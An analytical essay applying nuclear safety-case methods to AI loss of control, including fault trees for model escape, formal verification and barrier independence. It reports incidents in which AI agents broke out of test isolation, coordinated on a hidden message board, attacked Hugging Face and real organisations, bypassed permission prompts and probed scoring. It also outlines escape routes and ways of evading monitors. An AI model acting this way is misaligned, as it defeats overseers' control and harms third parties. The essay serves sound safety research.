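| Escape | Containment bypass | An agent copies its model to outside computers, a thief steals the model, or the developer publishes it and a user loses control of it |
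| Loss after release | Fuel damage in the storage pool | Agents working for many customers go wrong for the same reason, in systems that the developer cannot shut down |

An AI developer would have to consider training, testing, internal use, release and every place where a copy of the model runs, just as nuclear designers consider a reactor's operating modes. A published model is much like a reactor whose open containment staff cannot close in time. The IAEA says that the only way to prevent an unacceptable radioactive release in that situation is to prevent the accident itself. The developer cannot recall a published model, so the demonstration has to depend entirely on what the model is unable or unlikely to do.

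A gradual loss of control may be easier to handle, because one that takes months leaves time to act. The IAEA lets a designer treat some late containment failures, such as molten fuel eating through the concrete base, as accidents to mitigate rather than practically eliminate, provided there is evidence that the mitigation is effective and reliable enough. To make the same argument, a developer would have to show that somebody is measuring how much control has been lost and has the authority to restore it.

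### Paths on which nothing breaks

A gradual loss of control is hard to find by looking for parts that might fail, because every part may be working as designed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies methods that engineers developed for accidents that can happen without any part failing. Its four authors imagined a company whose software engineers use an AI coding agent, and based the company's safeguards mainly on documents published by AI developers. Their central method, systems-theoretic process analysis, treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps.

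1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them. The researchers named six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. In this case a safety team and a software engineer control the agent, and the agent changes the company's code.
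3. They take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it when it is harmful, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Seven control actions yielded 22 unsafe ones.
4. They work out what could explain each unsafe action.

One of the 22 is that the safety team shuts down an agent too late. The team might have seen the problem at once but needed approval, or the alert might have sat in a queue. Automated systems might have already picked up the harmful code, or the agent might notice the shutdown signal and act before it takes effect. If the delay came from the approval or the queue, no component has failed, and an engineer who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

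Analysts derive safety constraints from hazards by stating what must be true to prevent each one. If the hazard is that an agent outpaces its overseers, oversight must be faster than the agent for any action that matters to safety. If that fails, a fallback constraint requires the system to notice the gap and slow the agent down or hold back its output. An auditor could check whether a real company meets constraints like these. The researchers report that OpenAI takes about 30 minutes to review its coding agents' activity, which is long enough for an agent to do a great deal.

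A second method was to examine how controls can weaken while everyone works normally. When a company upgrades its model, for instance, the monitors are still tuned to the old one. Agents also read existing code before they write more, so their own habits gradually become the standard the company judges them by. A third method was to look for gaps in developers' published safety rules. The rules name someone who may authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the authority to pause or restrict its use. Developers may have given someone that authority without publishing it.

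The results are a good start on two of the five groups, fast loss and gradual loss during internal use. They help much less with training and don't cover anything outside the company. A language model generated about 250 scenarios to explain the unsafe actions, and another instance of the model sorted them into 35 types. The researchers checked the output but warn that it is a set of candidates, and that other analysts would probably have drawn the system differently and found different hazards. They also discarded a pattern in which information leaks through an agent's side effects, because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic. A nuclear designer would have to keep it on the list and present the safeguards as the reason it is extremely unlikely.

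The researchers did not rank the hazards or estimate how likely they are, because they thought any estimate based on public information would seem more precise than it was.

### From a list to a frequency

Probabilistic risk assessment is the standard way to supply that estimate. Analysts can work forwards from a starting event and ask at each barrier whether it holds, which produces an event tree. Or they can work backwards from the outcome and ask which combinations of failures would cause it, which produces a fault tree. Here is a small fault tree for one kind of escape, with invented numbers. A copy of the model ends up running outside the developer's reach if all three of these things happen:

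- An agent tries to copy the model out: 0.1 times a year.
- The limits on outgoing data fail, for either of two reasons:
  - someone has configured them wrongly: probability 0.01;
  - the agent finds a way around them: probability 0.01.
- Nobody stops the transfer in time, for either of two reasons:
  - the monitor misses it: probability 0.1;
  - the alert reaches staff too late: probability 0.1.

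Either problem with the limits can combine with either problem in the monitoring, so there are four routes to the outcome. If the events are independent, the frequency of each route is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ a year

The four routes together give about 4 × 10⁻⁴ escapes a year, or one in 2,500 years. That is 400 times too frequent for a developer whose limit is one in a million a year. The tree also helps the developer decide what to fix. Eliminating configuration errors would remove two of the four routes and halve the risk, but leave it 200 times over the limit.

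Treating the data limits and the monitor as independent is optimistic, because an agent that can get around the limits may well be able to fool the monitor too. If it always could, the frequency would triple to about 1.2 × 10⁻³ a year.

The four researchers decided against fault trees for loss of control. They think the technique traces accidents to failed components, misses dangerous interactions, and assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss may not have. These objections are not quite decisive. As the late alert in the example shows, analysts can add a design flaw to a fault tree once they know about it, and systems-theoretic analysis is a good way to find such flaws. A gradual loss is harder to include because there may be no attempts or breakdowns to count.

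### Where the numbers come from

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why analysts cannot assess an AI system by combining known failure rates for its parts, as they can with a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with separate failure rates. Its behaviour changes when the developer fine-tunes it or releases a new version, and an advanced system may find and exploit weaknesses that its designers missed. The paper compares the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

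One adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment keeps its structure but asks for less precision. Assessors begin with a taxonomy of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what it could affect. For each item, they assume the highest level plausible for that system and ask what new harms become possible. They also consider items in pairs, since cybersecurity knowledge is more dangerous in a system that has access to a network. Then they trace paths from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system, and place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

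Some inputs to the estimates come from benchmarks, adversarial testing, studies of the model's internal workings and experience with comparable systems. Where this evidence is lacking, assessors use structured expert judgement, which Wisakanto and colleagues expect to be the most common source for the steps that involve society. To check these judgements, assessors compare their models with test results, use standard reference examples for each band, and write down their assumptions. This should make an assessment consistent and easy to criticise, but it does not show that the estimated frequencies are right, and there is no record of past loss-of-control cases to compare them with.

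SaferAI, the organisation whose researchers assessed developers' safety frameworks, has built quantitative models of the risk from people using AI for cyberattacks. It divides an attack into steps, estimates a probability for each, and combines them. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and analysts can base the estimates on decades of intelligence about real attacks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* concludes that no stage of this method works for loss of control, because there is no accepted way to divide the paths into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still too immature to provide reliable inputs. One of the paper's four researchers works at SaferAI and helped build the cyberattack models.

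Nuclear safety models must be valid for their intended use, and the IAEA also asks analysts to identify the limitations of probabilistic models. AI analysts identify the limitations of their methods reasonably well, but have more difficulty showing that the methods are valid. The absence of past cases of loss of control does not by itself make the methods invalid, since engineers can assess a reactor vessel from measurements without a record of vessels that have burst.

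A developer could also validate some parts of the fault tree for escape with measurements. It can log its configuration errors and time its alerts. It can also instruct an agent to attempt sabotage and count how often the monitor misses it, although an agent following such an instruction may not behave like one acting on its own. The attempt rate is much harder to measure because it depends on what the model does when it is not under test, and the next model may behave differently.

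How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. If each number in the tree could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the frequency of escape could be anything from 4 in 10 million to about 1 in 5 a year. At the low end the developer meets a limit of one in a million, and at the high end it should expect an escape within about five years. These extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because they would partly cancel out. But if the analysts have underestimated the model's abilities, several of the numbers will be too low at once.

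Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up precision to cover many risks, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for a developer deciding which risks to work on first, but it is not enough to demonstrate that loss of control is extremely unlikely.

### Whether the list can ever be complete

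The most serious objection to this step is that nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do, and even perfect estimates would cover only the listed paths. A reactor contains known materials and a limited amount of energy, so physics restricts the ways it can breach its containment. An agent can write software, use any tool it has access to and talk to people. Unlike a reactor, an agent pursuing a goal may also search for a path its designers left out. Agents at one developer have already got past permission prompts by simulating keystrokes. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no one can enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm, and aim for a systematic sample instead.

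The contrast with reactors is real, but nuclear lists have had gaps too. The IAEA acknowledges that some earthquakes and tsunamis have exceeded the levels that designers planned for. After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, it required new designs to allow for portable equipment that could restore power and cooling. It also advises designers to add a margin, instead of relying on a frequency, when they cannot be confident how often an extreme natural hazard will occur. These ways of dealing with an imperfect list are mostly meant for known hazards that turn out to be larger than expected, whereas an AI agent might find a kind of path that nobody had considered.

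A bounding case requires the designer to know the worst case, but not every path to it. If a containment can withstand the largest hydrogen explosion that the plant's materials could produce, it can do so however the hydrogen formed.

A similar approach may work for part of the AI list. Before a model can run elsewhere, its weights (the numbers that define it) have to be copied there, and the files are large. If a model takes up one terabyte and the network lets out no more than one gigabyte a day, copying it would take at least 1,000 days however the agent started the transfer, so the developer would not need to list all the ways it could start one.

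But the bound applies only to that network. The agent might persuade an employee to carry a hard drive out, tamper with the limit itself, or train a much smaller model and send that. The developer now has to list every way out of the building instead of everything the agent might do. That list is shorter and much easier to check, but someone could still get it wrong.

Stix and colleagues similarly recommend limiting where an AI system works, what it can affect and what it has permission to do. They chose these limits because researchers do not yet understand well how a model's abilities and inclinations contribute to loss of control. A developer can withhold a permission without knowing how an agent would abuse it. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate people into granting more access, in which case the limits would depend on whether the people enforcing them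 could resist.

Bounding therefore helps more with some groups than with others. For fast loss during internal use, a developer could slow its agents to a speed at which staff can check them, but this would make the agents much less useful. For escape, it could restrict outgoing data, though this does nothing once it has published the model. Gradual loss has no obvious equivalent. Nobody has established how much of its code a company can let agents write, or how much of the checking it can let them do, before its staff can no longer take back control.

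## Showing that loss of control is impossible

A developer with a list of paths to loss of control, even an incomplete one, has to deal with each path. If it followed the IAEA, it would first try to show that the path is impossible. If that failed, it would argue that the path is extremely unlikely.

To meet the nuclear safety standard for impossibility, the designer must show that the laws of nature rule out the accident sequence without help from active components or operators. A relief valve therefore cannot support the argument, even if it has opened in every test for forty years.

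For example, many reactors carry boron in their cooling water because it absorbs neutrons and limits the chain reaction. If a slug of water with too little boron suddenly entered the core, the power might surge. The designer can rule this out by showing that not enough of this water could enter to cause a surge, or that the core would suppress the surge by itself.

A limit on outgoing data works like the limit on the volume of water. But software that enforces the data limit is an active component. A cable that physically could not carry data faster than the limit would come closer to passing the test.

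AI researchers have developed more ambitious arguments about the AI system itself. A developer could try to show that the system lacks the ability to escape control, prove mathematically that it will behave safely, or build it so that it has no goals to pursue.

### Lack of ability

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inability" argument, which is an argument that a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. This resembles the claim about the reactor core, because a system that cannot escape needs no monitor to catch it and no staff to shut it down. The argument also suits published models, since the developer no longer controls any barriers around them.

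The developer has to establish six things.

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has listed strategies by which the system or its users could cause the catastrophe.
2. The red team has designed safe "proxy tasks" that any system capable of those strategies should be able to do.
3. The system fails the tasks even after further training on examples of people doing them.
4. That training would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
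5. The system will remain incapable for as long as it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the system and its users are.

To test whether a system could gain power on its own, for example, the red team might ask it to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. To test whether it could steal a more powerful model, they might ask it to find weaknesses in a login system.

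The last three claims are hard to support. Clymer and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand well when further training brings out an ability. The system might be able to do the task by a method the examples do not show, the examples might be too few, or an advanced system might hide what it can do. The red team will also inevitably miss some strategies.

A finding that a system can't cause loss of control can also become outdated. The system may learn from its users, or somebody may train it further. Others may write better scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools), which Clymer and colleagues expect to keep making models more capable. A developer can watch for such changes and withdraw the model, but only if it has kept the weights secure.

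Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers establish a margin of safety by testing easier versions of each dangerous task and showing that the system is still far from being able to do the dangerous version. A margin helps only if it lasts as long as the system is in use, and experts have been poor at predicting how long it will last. David Dalrymple, who directed an AI safety programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected.

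In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 appeared to be far from able to copy out its own weights. It would be much harder to say this of the leading models of 2026. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists without help, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The test doesn't show that the model could escape, but the developer has to show that it couldn't, and a model this skilled is unlikely to fail at a basic step such as setting up an online account.

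*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would at first rely on their systems' inability to do serious harm, and would need other arguments once the systems crossed dangerous thresholds. Clymer and colleagues thought that any AI able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list, such as making enough money online to keep copying itself.

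The argument is still strong for a weak enough model. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that could write paragraphs but not much else. But even then, the argument wouldn't pass the nuclear industry's test for impossibility. An engineer can use physics to predict how a reactor core will respond in every operating condition. No comparable theory predicts the upper limit of what a model of a given size could do, so the developer has to generalise from the tasks it tried. Clymer and colleagues weren't trying to show impossibility, and they give 0.1% over the period of use as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe.

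### Mathematical proof

Tests can only sample what a system does, whereas a proof can cover every case at once. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe how developers could use proofs for AI. A "guaranteed safe" system needs three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
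- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

One example is an AI system that translates software from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave the same way as the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model describes what inputs the program will receive and what an attacker can do. If the verifier can prove that the translation meets the specification, nobody needs to understand how the AI produced it.

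#### The proof covers the model of the world

Engineers can write an adequate world model by hand for some systems, including aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for an AI system that deals with human users or the world economy, so they expect another AI system to learn the model from data. Systems that learn from data are often confidently wrong in new situations. In principle, a learner could avoid this by considering every possible theory and weighting each by the evidence, but the exact calculation is usually too large to carry out.

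People are especially hard to model. One solution is to require the proof to hold for every action in a wide range, rather than predict what a person will do. This is safer, but a wide enough range would make most systems impossible to approve, because somebody could do harm with almost any useful output.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. If the developer's list of paths is incomplete, the proof will be too.

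Dalrymple and colleagues show how an unreliable world model weakens a guarantee. Suppose that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification in the model will then meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The chance of failure could therefore be as high as about n × ε. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents took only one step an hour, guaranteeing a risk below one in a million a year would require an ε of no more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, the same as the limit per agent-hour without a proof. Most errors in the world model would probably be harmless, so the real risk could be far lower, but the proof can't show that. The developer would have to establish how often the world model is wrong instead of how often the agents misbehave.

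That may still be a good trade, because people can inspect a world model more easily than a neural network. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter through what the system observes or remembers, how it evaluates its plans, and how it carries them out.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two main replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them correct. Second, they argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. But this shows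 only that the AI could have such a model, and the developer needs one that people can check.

#### Harm is hard to specify

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The developer can use a substitute that is easier to measure, but an AI system that is good at pursuing goals may find ways to satisfy that measure and still do harm.

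Loss of control may be easier to specify than harm in general, at least if each path to it is specified separately. For example, "the model's weights do not leave this server" is fairly precise. But this requirement is only a substitute for preventing loss of control, and an agent could comply with it while training a much smaller model and sending that out. It is harder to specify that people can still stop the system and reverse what it has done, because this depends on what those people notice, understand and are willing to do.

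#### What a verifier can show

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from improvised trials to automated searches that look inside the system for weak spots. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every input only if they ran forever. A strong guarantee requires at least level 8, at which the developer knows how much it has left unchecked. At level 9 the verifier gives a reliable upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. At level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

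The main advantage of this approach is that people can trust a proof without trusting the AI that found it. Proofs are easier to check than to find, and a few hundred lines of code can check one that took an AI system months.

But a proof of zero probability holds only within the world model, and the hardware may not behave as the model assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They would like proofs to cover the chips and sensors too.

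Another reason many versions of the approach would fail the nuclear test is that they rely on active components. These check each output while the system runs, watch for signs that the world model is wrong, and switch to a backup if it is. They might help to show that loss of control is extremely unlikely, but only a proof about a system's fixed properties could help to show that it is impossible.

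#### What researchers have verified since

The largest test of these ideas is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024. It set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025 Dalrymple said it would no longer fund teams to develop specialised AI for this work, because he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities. Ammann, its director by May 2026, wrote that the programme had redirected the £18 million for that work to mathematical tools. She also thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on verifying what AI systems produce, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a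 demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

A programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed about a decade ago that formal verification can make software meaningfully more secure. A verified firewall could be a useful barrier against an AI agent, but the proof would cover only the firewall, not what the agent is able or inclined to do.

Proofs about neural networks are much less advanced. Ammann says it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network controlling a power grid will keep the grid stable. She favours certificates that an AI system can learn to construct, such as a function that works like a measure of energy. If the function always falls as the grid changes, the grid must settle down, and checking that it always falls is far easier than finding the function. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes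 that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally. It presents this as a vision, supported by partial results such as world models with a measurable error.

A general-purpose agent at work in a company lacks the clear definition of stability and the variables engineers can measure that a power grid has. No developer appears to have proved that such an agent will stay under control.

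### What undecidability rules out

Some computer scientists think such a proof is impossible in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues this from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. The argument has four steps.

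1. Suppose someone has a checker that can always tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program, and write a second program that runs the first one in isolation and then, if the first one stops, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people only if the first one stops.
4. By applying the checker to the second program, anyone could find out whether the first one stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

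The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that works for every possible program. People can still prove things about a particular program, such as that a program that only adds two numbers will stop. A developer needs a proof only about its own system, and can design the system to make the proof easier, much as engineers choose a reactor core whose physics they can analyse.

A developer can also use a checker that sometimes fails to reach an answer, and block everything it cannot clear. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this option because their definition of containment requires allowing every harmless action, which a safety engineer would not insist on. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid the problem similarly, since their verifier can reject any output without a valid proof.

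Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence could not help with problems like epidemics and climate change unless it could run any program and respond to the state of the whole world. This is a claim about how useful a restricted system would be, which computability theory cannot settle.

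The reply has some force for today's agents, which write and run programs, because no checker could correctly judge every program they might write. The developer would instead have to prove something about the computer the agent uses, for example that no program running on it can reach the network. That proof would hold whatever the agent wrote, as long as the computer behaved as its designers assumed.

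### A system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also helped write *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The second paper proposes removing the source of the danger by building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world but not act on it. People could use it for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely.

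Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the system. In an overview of the work, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that agency has three ingredients: intelligence, goals, and affordances, or the means to act. LawZero wants the system to have as much intelligence as possible while limiting the other two. One method is to train the system towards an objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the real world, so that it gains nothing by changing the world. LawZero may also let people ask only hypothetical questions.

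Of the three arguments about the AI system, this one most resembles the case of the reactor core. A system built so that it cannot have goals will not try to escape, so nobody has to stop it. An inability argument weakens as systems become more capable, but this one is meant to hold at any level of intelligence.

The latest result is theoretical. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a paper with a mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The framework responds to the worry that systems which learn to imitate people and achieve results can acquire goals nobody intended. Later that month, LawZero (2026) said NVIDIA had donated computing resources that would be essential for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. This suggests most of the experimental evidence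 is still to come.

The evidence will have to show that a real neural network has the properties of the ideal one. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a method of Bengio's in which a network estimates how probable each theory of the world is, given the data. Its estimates should approach the right ones with more training, but any real network will have had only limited training. Researchers would need to know whether the remaining error could include something like a goal. Fornasiere and colleagues also treat each ingredient of agency as a matter of degree, so they would have to show how small a tendency to pursue goals must be to rule out loss of control.

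Clymer and colleagues classify a lack of goals as a reason to trust a system that might be capable of harm. Such an argument needs evidence that the system will behave as intended in unfamiliar conditions and on rare inputs not covered by tests. Good behaviour in tests could not provide all of this evidence, though a proof about how training works might provide some of it.

Even a perfect predictor could become part of an agent. Someone could write a short program that asks it which command is most likely to achieve a goal, runs the command, reports the result and asks again. The combination would pursue the user's goal even though the predictor itself had none. LawZero could forbid such questions on its own servers, but safety would then depend on that barrier working, and the ban would not bind anyone who obtained a copy of the predictor.

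The proposal also does nothing about systems that are already agents. A developer that sells agents to write code or run a business could use a Scientist AI to help check them, but could not claim the agents themselves had no goals.

### What developers could show today

| Argument | What a developer could show | For which systems |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | Strong evidence that the system cannot follow the listed paths, until someone improves it | Weak models with a wide margin of safety, and probably not the leading models of 2026 |
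| Mathematical proof | That a component meets a precise specification, under stated assumptions | Some software, hardware and controllers in well-understood surroundings |
| Absence of goals | A theoretical case that a certain kind of predictor would pursue no goals | Possibly a future Scientist AI, but no agents |

Developers can show physical impossibility only for narrow sequences of events. For example, a model on a computer with no network hardware cannot send itself over a network, though somebody could still carry the disk away. Frontier agents are useful because they are capable, pursue goals and have access to the world, and a developer would have to give up at least one of these properties to make much use of the arguments in the table.

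Developers would sometimes do well to choose a system for which loss of control is impossible, just as reactor designers deliberately choose a core that suppresses its own power surges. A developer could use a weak model wherever one is good enough and, where nobody needs the system to act, one that only answers questions. For the remaining agents, it would have to argue that loss of control is extremely unlikely.

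## Building barriers that do not fail together

A designer who takes the second nuclear route argues that barriers make an accident extremely unlikely. The IAEA expects enough barriers against that accident sequence, each with a margin and independent of the others.

A barrier has a margin if it can withstand more than the worst load it should ever face. The designer works out every load and combination of loads that could act on the barrier, and shows that they stay below its limit. The design should also avoid "cliff edges", where slightly worse conditions would make the outcome much worse.

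Designers make barriers independent by installing spare equipment (redundancy), keeping it in separate places, using different designs (diversity), and arranging the systems so that a malfunction in one does not disturb another. Spare equipment alone is not enough, because two identical pumps would share any design error.

Some dependence between barriers is easy to miss. The event that starts an accident might also disable the systems that should respond to it. If a support system such as a power supply fails, it might disable several levels of defence. The IAEA therefore wants support systems to be as reliable as the barriers they support, unless the barriers can work without them.

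The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the aircraft manufacturer shows that they are independent. The agency's examples of shared causes of failure include a sensor that feeds several systems and a mistake in the requirements. It also tells manufacturers to check that no single event can damage both a system and its safeguard.

The IAEA and the FAA are both wary of relying on people. The IAEA asks designers to consider, for each essential operator action, what the operators would know, what conditions they would work in, and whether they would have time to spare. The FAA lets manufacturers count a crew's response to a failure as a safeguard, but not as a substitute for sound design.

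### Barriers against loss of control

AI developers have six main kinds of barrier. They can all share something with the others.

| Barrier | Purpose | What it may share with other barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Training for intended behaviour | Make the agent unlikely to attempt anything dangerous | Data and training methods, with any monitor from the same model family |
| Restricted access | Withhold passwords, tools and permissions | Login systems, with isolation and shutdown |
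| Isolation | Keep the agent away from other computers and other agents | Support services and software, with restricted access and monitoring |
| Monitoring | Detect dangerous actions | Logs and written reasoning that the agent itself produces |
| Human authorisation | Have a person approve risky actions | Alerts, with monitoring; staff, with shutdown |
| Shutdown | Stop the agent | Servers and administrator accounts, with isolation; staff, with human authorisation |

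Suppose an agent asks for permission to change security software, a monitor from the same model family summarises the request, and an engineer approves it after reading the summary. The developer might count the agent's training, the monitor and the engineer as three barriers. But if the whole model family has the same blind spot, the agent will fail to detect the harm in the change, the monitor will leave it out of the summary, and the engineer will see no reason to object.

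The developer's own incentives can weaken all six barriers, and a diagram of the computer systems would not show this. A company in a hurry to release a model may cut short the model's safety training, give agents broader permissions so that they finish sooner, and discourage staff from stopping a test over an ambiguous alert.

Developers can use the same methods as nuclear designers to reduce what their barriers have in common. They could monitor the agent with another company's model, although models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may have some of the same blind spots. A simple rule that blocks certain actions regardless of the reason has less in common with the agent than any model does. The shutdown controls could run on a separate network that no agent can reach, and someone outside the team that wants the test results could decide when to use those controls.

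### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose three barriers each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the barrier is needed. If their failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per demand

Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables all three. The probability that they fail together is then about

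0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per demand

The probability that all the barriers fail together is one in 20,000 instead of one in a billion, or 50,000 times higher. The other 95% of failures still have to coincide by chance, which adds less than one in a billion.

A fourth barrier with the same weakness would not help. If the developer made each of the three barriers ten times as reliable but 5% of failures were still shared, the chance of all three failing together would fall about tenfold, compared with a thousandfold if the barriers were independent. To reduce the chance of a shared failure to one in a billion, the developer would have to ensure that no more than one failure in a million was shared.

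The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have measured the equivalent figure for AI barriers. But a developer can see the problem without an exact figure. With one demand every ten years, a 5% share means about five losses of control in a million years, which is five times the limit of one in a million a year. With 1,000 demands a year, it means one every 20 years.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

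In July 2026, several of OpenAI's barriers failed together. The company was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, so it had switched off the safeguards that stop its released models from doing this. It relied instead on isolating each agent in a computing environment with no direct internet access. Agents installed any software they needed from an internal package store.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited flaws in the package store, a support system that could reach places the agents could not. This gave them access to the internet and to each other. Many of the agents had also been using the same login for the store. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

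METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated what the agents did next, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

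Monitoring worked several times, but it didn't lead anyone to stop the agents for good:

- **Around 26 May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a security test and found that agents were using the package store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
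- **5 July:** After the package store crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed its security tests on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems.
- **20 July:** While investigating a new alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

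Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response. It says that in early July its incident-response leaders didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. The IAEA's first question about an operator action is whether the operators would have the information they need, and OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not have it.

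Training had failed as a barrier too. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by probing systems outside the task, and that models did this more often as one training run went on. Flaws in the test then pushed many agents toward the same behavior. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. So hundreds of agents tested the isolation at once and for the same reason, rather than at random, unrelated moments.

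OpenAI's changes mostly address shared causes. Risky tests now run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. The company is isolating, restricting or replacing the support services that agents can still reach, and is blocking agents from changing their own network limits. It has also extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing, and says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

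Shutdown still depends largely on people. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The activity could therefore continue for an hour after the monitor finds a problem, and during the incident the agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. The company is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds, which would remove one essential step that now requires an operator.

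Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed that these changes would work. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and did not examine its fixes. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. OpenAI thinks the agents in the incident were looking for answers to the test, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. This affects the choice of fix because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that were trying to deceive the scoring system. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to check whether a developer's fixes address the root causes of such incidents.

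### The incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed. In August, the company found a fourth incident, seven months after it happened, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

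All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

Much depended on a single false assumption, that the tests were sealed off. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual security safeguards to measure what the models could do, which it says is safe only if the test is properly contained. Nobody was watching the logs in real time. The assumption also made the models less cautious, because it gave them a reason to treat real targets as part of the exercise.

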